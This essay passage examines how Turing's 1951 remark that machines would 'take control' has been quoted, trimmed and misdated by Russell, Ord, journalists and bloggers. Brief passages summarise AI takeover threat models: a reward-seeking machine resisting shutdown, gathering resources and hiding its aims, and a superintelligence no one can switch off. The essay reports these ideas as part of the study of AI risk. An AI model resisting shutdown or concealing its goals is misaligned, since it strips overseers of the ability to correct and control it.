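### Belief, judgement and tone

Turing's earlier statements make it very unlikely that he was only joking. He had told mathematicians, his employers, newspaper readers and philosophers that machines could rival human intellects, and he kept saying so after colleagues had tried to smooth things over. There is less evidence of what he thought about control. The closest parallel is his 1947 prediction that the computer would take over the work of its masters, which concerned who would do the planning, not who would govern. Still, a machine that does all the planning is close to having the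 kind of control Butler described, so Turing probably believed at least a mild version of the remark.

It is harder to show that he thought the outcome would be bad. He called it a danger in May 1951, and "very disagreeable" in 1948. But he treated dread of thinking machines as an emotion that needed no refuting, and near the end of the 1950 paper he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". In 1947 he had worried that frightened experts would get in the machines' way, whereas someone who wanted to warn the public would have sided with the experts.

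Turing was surely teasing, and he may have been teasing Polanyi in person. Polanyi was a regular on the '51 Society's panel, and Gonçalves recounts that he had used Gödel's theorem at a Manchester seminar in October 1949 to argue that people can do things machines cannot. In the talk, Turing answered an argument of this kind and then told the intellectuals that they would have plenty to do keeping up with the machines. If Polanyi was in the studio that week, he would easily have known that Turing meant him.

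## How do writers on AI risk use the line?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has quoted Turing's remark to academics, US senators and guests at a Norwegian government banquet. Each time he took Turing at his word and did not mention that some scholars think the remark was a joke. Russell co-wrote the leading textbook on AI and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on keeping advanced machines under human control.

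### How Russell quotes it

Russell's fullest version of the quotation has two sentences from Turing's last paragraph: the one in which machine thinking would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and the one in which the machines take control. He used both on a slide for his talk *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* (about 2020), in his essay *If We Succeed* (2022) for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and in his July 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. In the essay and the testimony, he correctly cites the Manchester talk and points readers to the archive that holds the typescript.

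Russell replaces the sentence between these two with an ellipsis. In that sentence, Turing said that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. His "therefore" comes straight after those reasons, but in Russell's version it comes straight after the claim that machines would outstrip people, so Turing seems to be arguing that whoever is most intelligent will rule.

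That is closer to Russell's own argument in the 2022 essay. He argues that people have power over the world and other species because of their intelligence, and that once they build machines more intelligent than themselves, they will have to find a way to keep power forever over things more powerful than they are. Russell is giving his own reason for a step that Turing left unexplained.

Russell also leaves out Turing's reference to *Erewhon*. Later in the same essay he mentions the book, along with Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, as a story in which people solve the problem by banning intelligent machines, but he doesn't say that Turing had cited it. He then describes a future in which people grow feeble as machines take over running civilisation, and illustrates it with E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909). That future resembles the gradual dependence in Butler's chapters much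 more closely than the future Russell attributes to Turing does.

Russell shortens the line further when he speaks. In his opening statement to the senators, Russell (2023), in *AI Regulation*, said that Turing "warned in 1951" of what would follow once "AI" outstripped people's feeble powers. Turing's phrase was "the machine thinking method". He could hardly have said "AI", since Russell's written testimony traces the term to a 1956 workshop. The transcript that Russell's centre published online puts "AI" outside the quotation marks around Turing's words, but the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* omits those marks, so readers cannot tell Turing's words from Russell's.

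In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a July 2024 talk to AI safety researchers, Russell quoted only ten words of Turing's line, "we should have to expect the machines to take control," and remarked that many in the audience had heard it before. He then imagined that Turing had been asking himself how people could keep power over more intelligent systems forever, and answered, "Obviously, we can't."

### From prediction to warning

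Russell's descriptions of the line have become darker. In 2022 he called it a "prediction", which is accurate, because Turing forecast an outcome without judging it. In 2023 he told the senators, "We have ignored this warning." He compared it to an email from an alien civilisation announcing its arrival, to which humanity sends an out-of-office reply. The comparison suits the Manchester talk better than the word "warning" does, because the aliens report a fact and leave the reader to decide whether to be alarmed.

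Russell went furthest in a speech at the Kavli Prize banquet in Oslo in September 2024, published as *What will happen if we succeed with artificial intelligence?* He first quoted the philosopher Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1609 that the mechanical arts serve "as well for hurt as for remedy". Russell gave climate change and nuclear weapons as examples of hurt. Then he quoted the same ten words from Turing and added, "Hurt, in other words, and lots of it."

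"In other words" implies that Turing had said much the same thing. But Turing did not mention harm in the Manchester talk, and some of the characters in *Erewhon*, the book he cited, expected the machines to treat them kindly. Russell added the judgement that losing control would be a disaster, though it is a reasonable one.

An undated lecture abstract on a University of Pittsburgh web page attributes even more to Turing. It says that he had good reason to be concerned, but that Russell would argue he was mistaken in thinking doom "inevitable". Turing expressed something like concern in the May broadcast but not in the Manchester talk, and he did not speak of doom in either. The abstract presents him as the pessimist so that Russell can offer a way out, a new kind of AI that is "provably beneficial to humans".

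Russell also writes in the 2022 essay that he believes Turing had in mind a takeover by machines pursuing "fixed objectives" that people have put into them and that turn out to conflict with human interests. Turing never said this. His child machine would pick up many of its likes and dislikes as it learned, so its objectives would not be fixed in Russell's sense. Nor did Turing argue, though someone could, that a schoolmaster with a pleasure key might accidentally teach the machine the wrong objectives.

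Russell's own reasons for concern do not depend on whether Turing was joking. He argues that people cannot fully and correctly specify what they want, and that a capable enough machine will pursue a badly specified objective even if it has to stop people from interfering. He adds that large language models, which learn by imitating human writing, may absorb human goals and pursue them on their own behalf.

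### Writers who manage without it, and some who quote other parts

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a very similar case in *The Precipice* (2020) without quoting Turing in the main text. Ord argues that humanity, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, controls its own future because of its unmatched intelligence. He says that if people build something more intelligent "without a very good plan to keep control", they should expect to lose that position. *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reproduces the relevant pages.

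Ord then explains how this might happen. A machine trained to maximise a reward would have reason to resist being switched off, since it could earn no reward afterwards. It would also have reason to gather resources and hide its aims until people could no longer stop it. He treats such a seizure separately from "a slow slide" in which people hand over more and more power. The ten words quoted from Turing could describe either. Only his reference to *Erewhon*, which the quotation omits, points towards the slow slide.

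Histories of AI risk do not always rely on the line either. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) begins its section on early ideas with Turing's 1950 paper, in which he admits having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". It cites I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, on the danger of losing control. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good explained more clearly than Turing how machines would surpass people, and he also gave a condition for people to remain safe.

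A much-read online account of AI risk quotes the Manchester talk at length, including the opening assumption and the mention of *Erewhon*. It introduces the passage by saying that Turing thought machines would "likely" take control of the world. "Likely" is a fair paraphrase, if a little cautious. Turing said it was "probable" that machines would outstrip people, and that people would have to expect them to take control "at some stage". The account adds "of the world", but Turing did not say what the machines would control.

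Journalists have also used the line. Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* reports a talk by Sir Dermot Turing, who feared that somebody would combine today's separate AI systems into one superintelligent program, and argued that nobody could switch it off once it had spread across the internet. The journalist, Michael Baxter, added Alan Turing's remark near the end, which makes it sound as if Turing had given the same warning as his nephew. Earlier in the article, Sir Dermot describes the sonnet interview as a comic blunder that nearly lost his uncle his job, but Baxter doesn't suggest that the remark about control might have been funny too.

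The blogger Alvy, by contrast, quoted the start of the talk's last paragraph, which mentions Galileo and intellectuals who fear for their jobs, but stopped before the line about machines taking control. His post, *Maquinaria inteligente*, appeared on the Spanish technology site Microsiervos in October 2026. He called the talk a premonition, mainly because Turing had foreseen machines that learn by trial and error and sometimes give wrong answers. His Spanish version translates "for the sake of argument" as "a modo de ejemplo" ("by way of example"), which makes Turing's assumption sound more casual than it was.

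### Recurring errors

Several mistakes recur when people repeat the line, most of them in reports of what Russell said. Many arose from the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of talks, which Russell gave in 2021. The opening lecture was titled "The Biggest Event in Human History" (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell*).

- **Wrong date.** Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), by a journalist who attended the first lecture, describes Turing's 1950 paper and then gives the line as something he said "at the time". A forum post about the lectures, HIFA's *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, dates it to 1936, the year of Turing's paper on computable numbers. It also runs one of Russell's own sentences, a definition of human intelligence, into the quotation from Turing. A commentary on the same lectures by APC, an international network of internet-rights groups, has the right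 year. Russell gives 1951 in his essay, his testimony and his later speeches, so the wrong dates are probably the reporters' mistakes.
- **Calling it an answer to a question.** The blogger Wladawsky-Berger, summarising Russell's 2022 essay, writes that Turing said it "while answering a question during a lecture". Russell had written that Turing "answered", but the question was Russell's own: "What if we succeed?" That question is at least close to Turing's, since he had proposed to look at the consequences of building the machines. In the 2023 testimony, however, Russell has Turing answering a different question, about how people can keep power over machines and make them safe. Turing did not discuss that in the Manchester talk.
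- **Merging it with the May broadcast.** Here Russell himself made the mistake. In a podcast interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Stuart Russell*, he recalled a 1951 radio lecture in which Turing said that machines would outstrip humanity, that people might be able to turn off the power "at strategic moments", and that the species would still be humbled. The first point is from the Manchester talk and the other two are from the broadcast. Russell was speaking from memory and said "I think he says". The Prospect journalist also joined the two talks, by inserting the broadcast's "then where should we be?" between two quotations from Manchester.
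- **Changing "should have to expect" to "should expect".** APC does this, and so does the introduction that the website Science Norway printed above Russell's Kavli speech. Russell has the correct words in the speech itself. The change makes Turing's forecast sound like advice.

Merging the two talks on the podcast also led Russell to criticise Turing unfairly. Russell said that Turing was wrong about the off switch, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would not let anyone use it. But Turing had only said that people would feel humbled even if they could keep the machines subservient by switching them off. In Manchester he said that the machines would take control, which suggests that he did not trust the switch. Sceptical scholars have also merged the two talks, to make Turing sound less worried.

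### The quotations compared

Every version below except Alvy's leaves out "for the sake of argument" and the remark about intellectuals' jobs. None of the quotations includes the reference to *Erewhon*, though the Prospect journalist mentions separately that Turing cited the novel.

| Writer and year | Words kept | Other words cut | Claim the line supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, slides, about 2020; Russell, essay, 2022; Russell, written testimony, 2023 | Machines outstrip people; machines take control | The machines not dying and talking to one another | People need a way to keep power over machines |
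| Russell, Senate statement, 2023 | "our feeble powers"; machines take control | "It seems probable"; "At some stage therefore" | Humanity ignored a warning |
| Russell, talk, 2024; Russell, Kavli speech, 2024 | Machines take control | The rest of the paragraph | People cannot keep power over such machines by default; great harm would follow |
| Prospect, 2021 | Machines outstrip people; machines take control; a question from the May broadcast | "It seems probable"; "therefore" | Success in AI would profoundly affect society |
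| APC, on the 2021 lectures | Machines take control "at some stage" | "therefore"; "have to" | Concern about general-purpose AI is not new |
| Information Age, undated | Machines take control "at some stage" | Everything before that sentence | People should prepare for superintelligent AI |
| Alvy, 2026 | The assumption, Galileo and the intellectuals' jobs | Machines outstripping people and taking control | Turing foresaw how people would react to AI |

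### What the text can support

People who quote the line to show that worry about AI is old have a fairly strong case, almost regardless of how seriously Turing meant it. Even if he was joking, his listeners already knew the idea, from Butler if not from the newspapers. Strictly, though, the Manchester talk shows that the forecast is old, and the May broadcast, which mentions "danger" and "anxiety", is better evidence of worry.

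The line works less well as a statement of the argument for AI risk. Neither Turing's full paragraph nor the ten-word version explains why machines would take control. Russell's essay and Ord's book give the argument, which would be just as strong or weak if Turing had never given the talk.

Quoting the line as an appeal to authority is the hardest use to defend, because it depends on Turing's sincerity far more than the others do. An expert's opinion supports a claim only if the expert really held it. Russell usually introduces Turing as "the founder of computer science", and he tried to persuade the Senate to act by telling it that Turing's warning had been ignored. Cutting the reference to *Erewhon* and the teasing of intellectuals also removes the parts most likely to make senators doubt that Turing meant it.

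Turing knew as much as anyone of his time about what computers might one day do, so his expectation that they would surpass people deserves respect. But even if he was serious when he said that machines would take control, he had no special knowledge of who would hold power once they surpassed people.
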